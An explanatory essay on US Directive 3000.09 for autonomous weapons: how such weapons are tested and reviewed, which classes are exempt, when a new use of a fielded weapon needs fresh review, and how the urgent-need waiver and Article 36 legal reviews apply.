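# Urgent need as an exception to full testing and review when autonomous weapons in service are put to new uses

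## How an autonomous weapon is tested and approved before use

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces normally test and review such a weapon for a stated use before they allow that use. Sometimes a threat appears that a weapon already in service might counter, but nobody has yet tested or reviewed it for that task, and a commander feels unable to wait.

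Suppose small drones are attacking an air base abroad. The base has an autonomous gun, which the army tested and approved for shooting down rockets and mortar rounds. Nobody has tested it against drones, which can hover, change course and fly among friendly aircraft, but the commander wants to use it against them tonight. American bases have in fact seen a surge in unauthorised drone flights lately. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on a memo of November 5 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". This would presumably include delays for further testing.

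The best-documented rules for such a case are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 ("the Directive" below). The stated purpose of the first version, the Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

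The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the 2023 reissue to changes in the department and the world, and to a rule that directives need periodic renewal. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gives a fuller explanation in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He says the old text was widely misread, with campaigners outside the department thinking it was stockpiling killer robots and many officials inside thinking the policy banned autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine had also shown that AI-enabled weapons are useful where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the new text looked designed to ease such weapons into the arsenal by clarifying the review process. The two accounts are compatible, since officials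 are more likely to attempt a review they understand.

A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the Directive and ordered yearly reviews afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still carried the January 2023 text. No replacement is publicly known, so the requirements and paragraph numbers below are from the 2023 version.

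### Three kinds of weapon

The definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that technical sophistication matters little.

The Israeli Harpy, a drone built to attack radars, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. According to Gregory Allen's CSIS article *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the Harpy in its autonomous mode circles over an area for up to nine hours, searching for emissions that match a library of enemy radars stored on board. It then homes in on the source and attacks. A person decides where to send the drone but does not choose which radar it attacks. The design is decades old, and a weapon does not need machine learning to work this way.

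An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but its operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships at close range, works this way in its automatic mode. A sailor normally controls the gun directly. When more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track, the operator switches to automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than a human could. The Navy has deployed Phalanx since 1980 and, Horowitz notes, has used it in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups Phalanx with the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems as long-standing weapons that can, under defined conditions, fire without a person triggering each shot.

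With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects a target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon is meant to engage only those. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, where the pilot picks an aircraft, launches, and leaves the missile to steer itself. Under the Directive, a specific group means something such as a particular formation of tanks, and "any tank of this model" is too broad.

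The boundary is harder to draw in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected. The article also discusses the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same hardware can therefore fall into different categories depending on how a military intends to use it.

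### From testing to fielding

The Directive does not set out one fixed timetable, and in practice the steps overlap. They run roughly as follows.

Early in the process, engineers use developmental testing to find out whether the weapon does what its designers specified and how it fails when it does not. Alongside this they carry out verification, which checks the hardware and software against the specification, and then validation, which checks that they do the job users need. They also look for emergent behaviour, which is unplanned behaviour that appears only in complex surroundings, and repeatedly probe the software for weaknesses to cyberattack. If the weapon contains AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. For the gun at the air base, engineers would learn at this stage whether its sensors detect a mortar round in time and whether its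 computer predicts the round's path correctly.

Operational testing assesses whether typical users can make the weapon do its job under realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and takes countermeasures. A separate Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the standards and approves the test plans for the largest programmes and others that office oversees.

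Testers also check the weapon's limits in time and space. It must complete an engagement within the period and area that its commander and operator intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. The geographic limit is new in the 2023 text. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, reads the passage as a ban on fielding weapons with no limits in time and geography. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, also notes that the standard for testing has loosened. In the old text, testing and training would "ensure" that weapons performed as required, whereas in the new one they "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The new wording more accurately describes what a test can show, but someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

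Safety checks deal with failures, which include coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. Engineers examine the physical and software safeguards, the protection against tampering, and the cybersecurity that should keep outsiders from interfering. The Directive requires the services to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not require the lowest possible risk. A risk that is acceptable for a gun in an empty desert may not be acceptable for the same gun beside a town.

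The military services must also certify that operators have learned the weapon's capabilities and the doctrine and tactics for using it. This is meant to ensure that they can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the central phrase of American policy since 2012. The Congressional Research Service explains the phrase as human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon. The phrase does not require a person to approve every shot, so a crew has to know what the weapon will do by itself, under which conditions it goes wrong, and how to switch it off.

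In the legal review, lawyers decide whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. They must do this when a service intends to acquire a weapon and again when it intends to modify one. Hegseth's memo of November 2026 pressed for speed but kept this step for counter-drone weapons. Vincent reports that it requires the department's components to send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the legal adviser of the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

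Fielding is the decision that the weapon is ready for real operations. The term covers any release for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments, however the department bought the weapon. A prototype that a unit takes into combat counts as fielded. After fielding, the service that owns the weapon must keep monitoring it for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing.

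### Senior review

Most weapons need only these steps. For certain autonomous weapons, the Directive also requires three top officials to approve the weapon twice.

The first approval comes before formal development, roughly when a programme has shown that its technology is mature and moves on to engineering a product. Research, prototyping and experiments can go ahead without it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must all approve. At this stage they review a design and a set of plans. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that plans for testing exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

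The second approval comes before fielding. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the colleague from Research and Engineering; the other two stay the same. Under paragraph 4.1.d they verify seven things:

1. Demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement with this weapon, and can use it with care and within the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.
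2. Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures are in place. So is a monitoring regime to catch changes in the surroundings, the data inputs or the use of the weapon that could contribute to failures.
3. Testers have assessed performance and reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action, with a rigour that matches the harm an unintended engagement or outside interference could do. They have also shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.
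4. Adequate training, tactics and doctrine exist, undergo periodic review, and give operators and commanders an understanding of what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do.
5. Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the state of the system, and follow clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.
6. Any use of AI in the weapon will be consistent with the department's AI ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI.
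7. Lawyers have completed the legal review, in coordination with the General Counsel.

The department may not field the weapon without the officials' approval, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

The two stages now have fourteen criteria in total, up from eleven in the 2012 version. Two of the new criteria concern AI and the third concerns risks to non-targets. Experts on the process disagree about how demanding it is. Horowitz calls it a simple checklist, drawn from existing rules, that any sound weapon should be able to meet. Allen, writing for CSIS in 2022, thought the review extremely demanding and offered as proof that no part of the department had tried to pass it. But if many officials believed the policy banned autonomous weapons, as Horowitz reports, they would not have tried however easy the review was. Later practice is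 hard to judge from outside. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### The four exempt classes

Paragraph 1.2.d of the Directive exempts four classes of weapon from senior review but gives no reasons. Horowitz explains the exemptions for the defence of bases and ships and for non-lethal systems by saying that existing reviews already do enough to make these systems safe. Readers have to infer the reasons for the other exemptions.

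1. *Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.* An operator has already selected the target, so the decision that most concerns the senior officials stays with a person. If the weapon also has an autonomous mode, this exemption does not cover it.
2. *Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board.* They may select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people, and only in local defence against attacks that are time-critical or that come in overwhelming numbers. Militaries have decades of experience with such defences. An attack of this kind also leaves little time for a person to choose each target.
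3. *Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.* These too may select only materiel. The likeliest reason is that the department extended the logic of crewed ships to uncrewed ones.
4. *Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.* The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. A jammer that picks the wrong radio link can do harm, but it does not fire anything at anyone.

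The exemptions have grown since 2012, when there were three. The one for defending bases and ships then covered only occupied bases and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. Scharre explains that this kept people near the weapon who could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. Since 2023 the weapon may be located elsewhere and defend the base over a network. Scharre also finds it odd that weapons in the newest class, which defend uncrewed vessels, do not have to be responding to a time-critical or saturation attack, so on this point the rule is looser where fewer lives are at stake on the defended side. That makes sense if the concern is for the crew, but less sense if it is for other people within range.

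A weapon that is exempt from senior review still needs testing, operator training and a legal review. The testing requirements in Section 3 apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. Officials should also document why they think a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this as adding a box to the acquisition process that someone has to tick, so that no weapon goes unexamined.

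Officials can also think the policy is stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. Allen pointed out in an article for CSIS that no such rule existed, and that the applications Pelini had in mind were expressly exempt from senior review.

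The gun at the air base probably belongs to the second class, whether it fires at mortar rounds or at drones, provided that an operator supervises it and can stop it. In that case the commander does not need the three senior signatures, but still lacks test results against drones and a crew trained to use the gun on them. Paragraph 2.12 of the Directive requires combatant commanders, the officers in charge of US operations in each region, to use such weapons in ways consistent with their testing, operator training and approval.

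## When a fielded weapon counts as being put to a new use

The army tested the gun at the air base against rockets and mortar rounds, so few people would dispute that firing it at drones is a new use. Most cases are harder to classify. Every battlefield differs somewhat from the test range, and an army could never use its weapons if it retested them for every difference.

### The five grounds for a new senior review

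The Department of Defense sets its threshold in paragraph 1.2.c(2) of the Directive, which concerns modified versions of autonomous weapons that have already passed senior review. A modified version needs both stages of the review again if it differs substantially from the approved weapon in any of these respects:

- *Algorithms.* For example, engineers replace the software that tells a missile from a bird.
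- *Intended missions.* The navy wants a weapon that has guarded its own harbour to attack an enemy's.
- *Intended operating environment.* A weapon meant for the open sea moves to a crowded strait.
- *Intended targets.* A munition that hunts radars will now hunt trucks as well.
- *Expected enemy countermeasures.* An enemy who used to rely on jamming has acquired realistic decoys.

Of these grounds, only new algorithms change the weapon itself. The others concern what users want it to do and what it is likely to encounter, and changes in these can matter just as much. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that AI trained on limited or biased data may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings.

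The Directive does not define "substantially", but the rest of the sentence requires the difference to put the weapon outside the scope of what the officials approved. Whether a difference is substantial therefore depends on how broadly they worded the earlier approval. Permission to attack "enemy air defences" could cover missile launchers and command vehicles, which would fall outside permission to attack three named types of radar. The department has declined to discuss individual reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how broad its approvals usually are.

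Officials who are unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the department created in 2023 to support the senior reviewers. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, Horowitz said the group would gather the information that senior leaders need, and indicated that it would not make the decisions itself. The military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies may ask for its advice. Regional commanders are not on that list, and would presumably have to go through the service that owns the weapon.

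The five grounds also apply only to weapons that have already received senior approval. The gun at the air base never received it because it was exempt. For an exempt weapon, officials must instead decide whether the new use still fits one of the exempt classes.

### Weapons that nobody has modified

Paragraph 1.2.c(2) refers to "modified versions", and paragraph 4.1.a, which repeats the rule, refers to a "variant" of an existing weapon. But a commander can send a weapon to a different town, or use it against a different kind of target, without anyone changing its hardware or software. It is unclear whether the five grounds apply in such cases.

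On a narrow reading of the Directive, a new use of an unmodified weapon does not require review, because there is no modified version to review. The Directive's flow chart supports this reading. It starts when someone proposes a weapon, or a modification of one, for formal development or fielding, and an unmodified weapon in service has already passed that point.

The text also supports a broader reading, under which a new intended target might be enough to make the weapon a variant. Four of the five grounds can change without any engineering work, and paragraph 4.1.a lists changes to the "intended mission set" beside changes to the algorithms. The broader reading fits the policy's purpose better, since an unintended engagement does the same harm whether or not the software has changed. However, the narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "modified", and an officer short of time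 has good reason to prefer it.

The duties of combatant commanders close part of the gap. Under paragraph 2.12.c, they must ensure that nobody employs or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exempt classes without specific senior approval. The word "employs" covers a change of use even if the weapon is not modified. But the paragraph does not help when the old and new uses are both exempt, as with the gun whose targets change from mortar rounds to drones. It also helps little when a weapon already has senior approval and the commander believes that this approval covers the new use.

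Paragraph 2.12.a is wider. It requires commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing, training and approval. If testers tried a munition only against radars, a commander who launches it at trucks is hardly acting consistently with the testing. The department's ethical principles support the same conclusion for weapons that contain AI, because they require AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and the department to test them within those uses throughout their service life.

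Together, these paragraphs forbid most untested new uses of an unmodified weapon, but they provide no procedure. Paragraph 2.12.a does not specify which official a commander should approach or which tests would make the new use acceptable, and because it is unclear what counts as "consistent with", readers could disagree about how closely the old tests must match the new use.

### Operating states and when to test again

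The testing rules in Section 3 of the Directive have a separate trigger, which applies to exempt weapons too. It uses two engineering terms.

An operating state is a description of what the weapon is doing at a given moment. It can be a single value, such as "standby", or a list of values, such as "radar on, tracking one object, armed, operator connected". A state transition matrix is a table of the states that the weapon can move between. A much simplified table for a semi-autonomous drone might look like this:

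| Current state | Can it start searching? | Can it wait for the operator? | Can it attack? | Can it fly home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Waiting for the operator | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Flying home | No | No | No | – |

The drone has to wait for the operator before it can go from searching to attacking. The single "No" in the top row keeps a person in charge of choosing the target.

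After a weapon's initial operational testing, any change to it must be checked enough to show that critical safety features still work. Testers must use the department's best methods, with simulation and other automated tools where feasible, and must look for new operating states. Each new or revised state then gets additional tests if the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation orders them. A change to the matrix "may require" new operational testing of the whole weapon.

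The matrix is probably treated separately because a new transition can put a weapon into an existing state at a time when it would not have entered that state before. The number of possible transitions also grows quickly as states are added. A weapon with ten states has up to 90 direct transitions between them, and an eleventh state can add 20 more.

A new use of an unmodified weapon changes neither the weapon's states nor its matrix. In that case, the owning service's duty under paragraph 3.d to keep monitoring the weapon's surroundings matters more.

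### Five hypothetical cases

*A base-defence gun moves to a convoy.* The army mounts the air-base gun on a truck to protect a convoy against the same rockets and mortar rounds. If an operator supervises it and it fires only at incoming rounds, it remains exempt from senior review, since the exemptions cover vehicles, crewed or not, as well as bases. The gun still needs more testing, because its surroundings have changed and engineers have to adapt its mount, and probably its software, to a moving vehicle. The crew can mark fixed no-fire sectors at the base, but on the road, houses and other vehicles keep passing through the gun's field of fire. The crew would need training for this before the commander could satisfy paragraph 2.12.a.

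*The same gun is set to engage crewed boats.* The commander of a coastal base wants the gun to stop small boats that rush the harbour. The exemption for base defence covers only materiel targets, and the Directive does not explain whether equipment with people inside counts as materiel. Long-accepted defensive weapons such as Phalanx can engage aircraft, which may have pilots, so a lawyer could argue that crewed boats qualify. The safer reading is that a weapon which selects occupied boats is selecting people. On that reading, paragraph 2.12.c requires specific senior approval even if the gun's crew only has to turn a switch. The five grounds do not apply, because there is no earlier senior approval to compare with, and the gun would need its first senior review. Testers would also have to find out whether the gun can tell an attacker from a fishing boat.

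Suppose that a munition that selects targets by itself passed senior review for use against radars in open country, and is now used to attack trucks in a town. The targets and the environment have both changed, and the mission probably has too. A working air-defence radar in open country is very likely to be military, whereas most trucks in a town belong to civilians. Almost any sensible meaning of "substantially" would cover these changes. If the munition finds radars by their emissions, it needs different sensors or software to find trucks. That is a modification, so paragraph 1.2.c(2) plainly applies. The case is harder if the munition's software could recognise trucks all along. Then nobody has modified anything, and a new senior review is needed only on the broader reading of the text. Paragraph 2.12.a would still rule out the attack if nobody had tested the munition for it.

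*A semi-autonomous drone chooses its own targets when its link is jammed.* In the table above, an engineer changes the "No" between searching and attacking to "Yes, if the link is lost". The four states stay the same, but the drone is now an autonomous weapon while its link is jammed. Having that mode means it loses its exemption. Paragraph 1.2.c(1) requires senior review whenever a modification turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, whether or not the difference is substantial. Paragraph 2.12.c leads to the same result if the mode was already in the software and the unit only enables it.

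Under the American definitions, a drone is still operating semi-autonomously when it loses its link and carries on towards a target its operator has already chosen. Just Security gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. The operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal.

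*An unchanged weapon faces a new decoy.* The enemy starts to put out inflatable launchers that fool the weapon's sensors. The weapon's mission, place, targets and mode of operation have not changed, so this is not strictly a new use, but the old test results now predict its performance less well. The monitoring duty in paragraph 3.d should therefore lead to more testing. A new senior review is unlikely on the narrow reading, even though enemy countermeasures are one of the five grounds. If the service then writes new software to recognise the decoys, it has modified the weapon, and officials must ask whether the new version differs substantially from the old, so fixing the problem can lead to more review than leaving it alone.

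### The trigger in international law

More than 170 states are bound by a differently worded rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because the article covers methods as well as weapons, it can apply to an unmodified old weapon.

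*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), interprets the article broadly. According to the guide, reviewers cannot judge a weapon without considering how its users expect to use it, and a weapon may pass in one use and fail in another. It calls for another review if a modification alters a weapon's function, or if anyone modifies a weapon after it has passed. An ICRC factsheet extends this to methods of warfare that change after an initial review.

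Reviewers have to consider the normal or expected use of a weapon, but can leave out the countless ways someone might misuse it. The lawyers who first examined the radar-hunting munition therefore had no duty to think about trucks in a town. Once commanders plan to use it that way, however, that use is expected, and the first review cannot settle whether it is lawful. Lawand and colleagues also recommend that reviewers attach conditions to an approval where a weapon would be hard to use lawfully in some settings, and that these conditions go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. A commander would learn much more from a condition such as "open country only" than from the word "substantially".

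Buchan uses a narrower test, under which an existing weapon or method counts as new only after a material change. For example, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel does not. He also distinguishes methods of warfare, which are structural ways of using weapons, from the particular tactics and techniques that troops use on the battlefield. High-altitude bombing and attacks by drone swarms are methods.

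The distinction between a new method and a tactic matters in urgent cases. If an army adopts the radar munition as its standard weapon against trucks in towns, that looks like a new method. A unit that uses it this way once, in an emergency, can more easily call it a tactic, so the least prepared uses may be the most likely to escape formal review.

Some governments set a lower threshold. Buchan quotes a 2016 British statement under which "any change" in a system's use or capability leads to further review. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons to their whole life, including their time in service. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require continuous review. The British rule would cover at least the first four hypothetical cases and is the easiest to apply, but read literally it would require legal review of many trivial changes.

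The United States is not a party to the protocol but carries out legal reviews as a matter of policy. As Buchan notes, it reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not methods of warfare in general. Since the Directive ties its legal reviews to acquisition and modification, an unmodified weapon in a new role can miss the legal review as well as the senior review. The law of war still applies to every attack, but the commander may have to judge whether an attack is lawful without a fresh review of the weapon.

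### When software chooses the target

All these rules depend on people agreeing on what the weapon is. Two critiques published in 2026 argue that this is becoming difficult, because the software that selects a target may run outside the munition that hits it.

The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, goes further and argues that officials still read the Directive's definition as referring to the drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving to software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. Bondar and Mande expect such software to select and engage targets without an operator soon. They would extend the definition to any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human intervention, whether it is part of a munition or is software that commands one.

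Suppose a network suggests targets, an operator approves each one, and a drone attacks it. An update then removes the need for approval. The drone is unchanged and still attacks whatever target it receives. But it no longer fits the Directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which requires an operator, defined as a person, to select the target. By itself it doesn't fit the definition of an autonomous weapon either, because it doesn't select targets. The definitions cover this case only if officials treat the network and the drone as one weapon system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence this way because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. The Directive's present text may allow this reading, but it also excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which gives a programme office grounds for leaving the software out.

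Software that only advises people is harder to classify. In Just Security, Noah Tan discusses "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI agents that plan and carry out tasks in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan finds it unclear where such agents fall under the Directive. Buchan would include some advisory software in legal reviews under Article 36. He classes Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggest people and buildings as targets, as means of warfare even though humans make the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so that classification would not bring such software under review there.

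Tan thinks the Directive needs clearer definitions but no overhaul. Tan also pays more attention to the difference between what a weapon can do and what its users allow it to do. The Directive's current wording handles that difference awkwardly. It defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do, so a drone with an unused autonomous mode meets both definitions.

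The CSIS wording would classify weapons by capability, so such a drone would count as autonomous from the day it entered service. Enabling the mode under jamming would then no longer change its category, and the senior officials would already have reviewed it. But many weapons that never use their autonomous modes would also need senior review. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update of the Directive, endorses neither approach. It directs the department to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI but does not define an autonomous weapon.

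## What counts as urgent and who can grant the exception

Some new uses require senior review, and sometimes commanders cannot wait for it. Paragraph 4.2 of the Department of Defense's 2023 Directive lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest civilian, waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The Under Secretaries for Policy, for Research and Engineering, and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, may request the waiver.

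### The waiver in paragraph 4.2

These four people also carry out the senior review, three of them at each stage. All three reviewers must agree before a weapon passes, but any one of the four can request a waiver. An official who wants to field a weapon that a colleague is holding up could therefore ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. The Directive does not require the other reviewers to agree to the request or even to give their views, though a careful Deputy Secretary would ask for them.

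A commander in the field, the combatant commander for the region and the service that owns the weapon cannot request a waiver themselves. They have to persuade one of the four officials who can. For a combatant commander the natural choice is the Vice Chairman, because combatant commanders already go through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to identify needs that autonomous weapons might meet (paragraph 2.12.e). The Directive names an office to receive requests for senior review but none for waiver requests, and it sets no deadline for an answer. A base commander who wants permission the same day depends on how quickly several headquarters can pass a message to Washington.

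There are good reasons to keep the decision at that level. A commander under attack knows the threat best, but is also under the most pressure to underrate the danger to other people nearby. A mistake can also do damage well beyond the base, and a base commander is poorly placed to weigh that risk. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the Pentagon about the Directive that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an incident. He added that this gives adversaries a reason to provoke incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems".

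The Directive does not define urgent military need. An attack in progress would count under any reading. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a weapon that would help in a war expected next year, or one that a rival already has. Hegseth called small drones "the defining threat of our time" in his November memo, according to Vincent. If a threat of that kind is enough, the need will stay urgent for years and almost any counter-drone weapon could qualify.

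Paragraph 4.2 also sets no time limit. A waiver that the Deputy Secretary grants for one week of attacks could remain in force for years unless it has an end date. The Deputy Secretary does not have to give reasons, attach conditions or order a proper review later, but could choose to grant a stricter waiver, for example one that covers a single base for 30 days.

The president's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, sets much stricter terms for waiving a rule on software suppliers than the Pentagon sets for skipping the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the White House's AI policies, but allows exceptions where national security requires them. An exception can last at most a year and must include measures to reduce the risk. The head of the agency must also report it in writing to two of the president's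 assistants within 30 days.

The waiver covers only Section 4 of the Directive and paragraph 1.2.c, which together set out the senior review. The testing rules are in Section 3, so they still apply. Combatant commanders must also still use weapons consistently with their testing and training, under paragraph 2.12.a. It is less clear whether the waiver covers the legal review, because the Directive requires that review both inside and outside Section 4.

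Weapons already in service raise a further drafting problem. Paragraph 2.12.c forbids commanders to use a weapon outside the exempt classes without "specific approval in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c". Paragraph 4.2 lifts the requirements of 1.2.c but does not mention 2.12.c. Read very literally, this could leave the commander without specific approval even after the Deputy Secretary has granted a waiver. It makes more sense to treat the waiver as a substitute for the approval, because otherwise the waiver would be useless for new uses of fielded weapons. A Deputy Secretary could avoid the argument by naming the new use in the waiver.

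### Exemption, waiver and deferral

Exemptions, waivers and deferrals work differently, though people often call all three "exceptions". An exemption is a standing rule that a class of weapons or uses needs no senior review. A waiver lifts a requirement in a particular case. A deferral keeps the requirement but lets the service meet it after fielding the weapon.

While an operator supervises the gun and it fires at incoming attack drones, it probably falls under the exemption for base defence, so nobody has to grant an exception. But that exemption covers only the interception of "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A mortar round in flight is always part of an attack, whereas a drone above the base may only be filming. Vincent reports that recent drone flights over American bases have raised fears of surveillance. If the gun shoots down camera drones, it is arguably not intercepting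 an attack, and the exemption would not apply even though the gun has an operator and its target is a machine. An army lawyer could reply that reconnaissance often comes just before an attack, and that the crew cannot see whether a drone carries explosives. This is a good argument at a base that drones attack every night, but it is weaker at one they rarely attack.

The commander would need a waiver to use the gun outside the exemption without waiting for senior review. For example, the drones may come from so many directions, at all hours, that the commander wants to leave the gun in automatic mode with nobody at the controls. The gun would then no longer be operator-supervised. One of the four officials could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver would save time but provide no evidence that the gun can tell a hostile drone from a friendly one.

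A deferral would let the crew fire at drones straight away, but the army would still have to run the missing tests over the following weeks and produce the results. The Directive has no general clause that allows such a deferral, although the procurement rules for urgent needs come close to allowing one.

In the original case, where a supervised gun fires at attacking drones, the waiver in paragraph 4.2 does not help the commander. The gun is already exempt from senior review, and the waiver does not cover the lack of testing and training under paragraph 2.12.a, which is the actual obstacle. This kind of emergency is probably common, since defensive weapons are the ones that most often face an unexpected threat at short notice.

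The army can solve the problem by supplying what is missing, with a quick test, some training and revised tactics. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary could presumably also order an exception to 2.12.a, because the Directive is department policy, not a statute. The Directive has no urgent procedure for either option.

A commander with drones overhead may also fire first and justify it as self-defence, which American rules of engagement treat as both a right and a duty. For bases in the United States, the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes December 2025 guidance giving commanders discretion to defend their airspace against all kinds of drone threats. Such authority to shoot at drones does not establish that an untested autonomous gun is a suitable weapon for the job. The case for using the gun is strong if nothing else can hit the drones, and much weaker if the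 base also has machine guns or jammers that the troops know how to use.

### Urgent needs in procurement

American procurement rules use a similar phrase, "urgent operational need", for a validated request for equipment. *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, describes how such requests work when they concern more than one service. The table compares these joint requests with the condition in paragraph 4.2.

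| | Urgent military need | Joint urgent operational need |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To skip the senior review of an autonomous weapon | To get equipment quickly |
| Definition | None | A gap in an ongoing, named operation that could cost lives or make a critical mission fail |
| Who may ask | Any of four senior officials | Anyone, if a general or equivalent certifies the request |
| Who decides | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | The Joint Staff |
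| Time limit | None | Delivery within about two years |

A parallel category, the joint emergent operational need, covers operations that a command expects but has not begun. The guide describes rules from 2018 to 2020, and the department has been overhauling its requirements system since 2025, so some of the offices and steps may have changed.

If the base commander wanted a new radar and software so that the gun could track drones, the request would go through these steps:

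1. Someone at the base fills in a short form about the threat and the missing capability. The first general, admiral or senior civilian executive in the chain of command who agrees that the need is urgent certifies it.
2. The combatant command considers the request and, if it approves, forwards it to the Joint Staff in Washington.
3. A Joint Staff board looks at the options, including equipment that the government already owns and solutions that need no equipment. The Joint Staff usually validates an urgent need within days or a couple of weeks.
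4. The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, an office under the Deputy Secretary's control, assigns a sponsor to provide the solution, in this case probably the army. The sponsor has to take the money from lower-priority work.
5. The project's manager proposes a solution and a plan for testing it. The official who approves the project decides, after consulting the users, which faults the manager must fix first and which risks the users can accept.
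6. The manager briefs the combatant command on what the equipment can and cannot do, and the command decides whether the known risks are acceptable.
7. Within six months of fielding, the combatant command assesses whether the equipment meets the need.

The two-year limit applies to finding and delivering a solution, not to how long the base may keep using the equipment or the command may keep accepting the risk. If the equipment has lasting value, the sponsor can move it into a regular programme.

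The guide says that for these projects "Fast is more important than perfect", and that a 70 per cent solution today is better than a complete one in five years. It calls the figure notional and says managers should tell users about the limitations. The principle works well for a radio with a short battery life, but if a gun selects its own targets, the missing 30 per cent might include the ability to recognise friendly aircraft.

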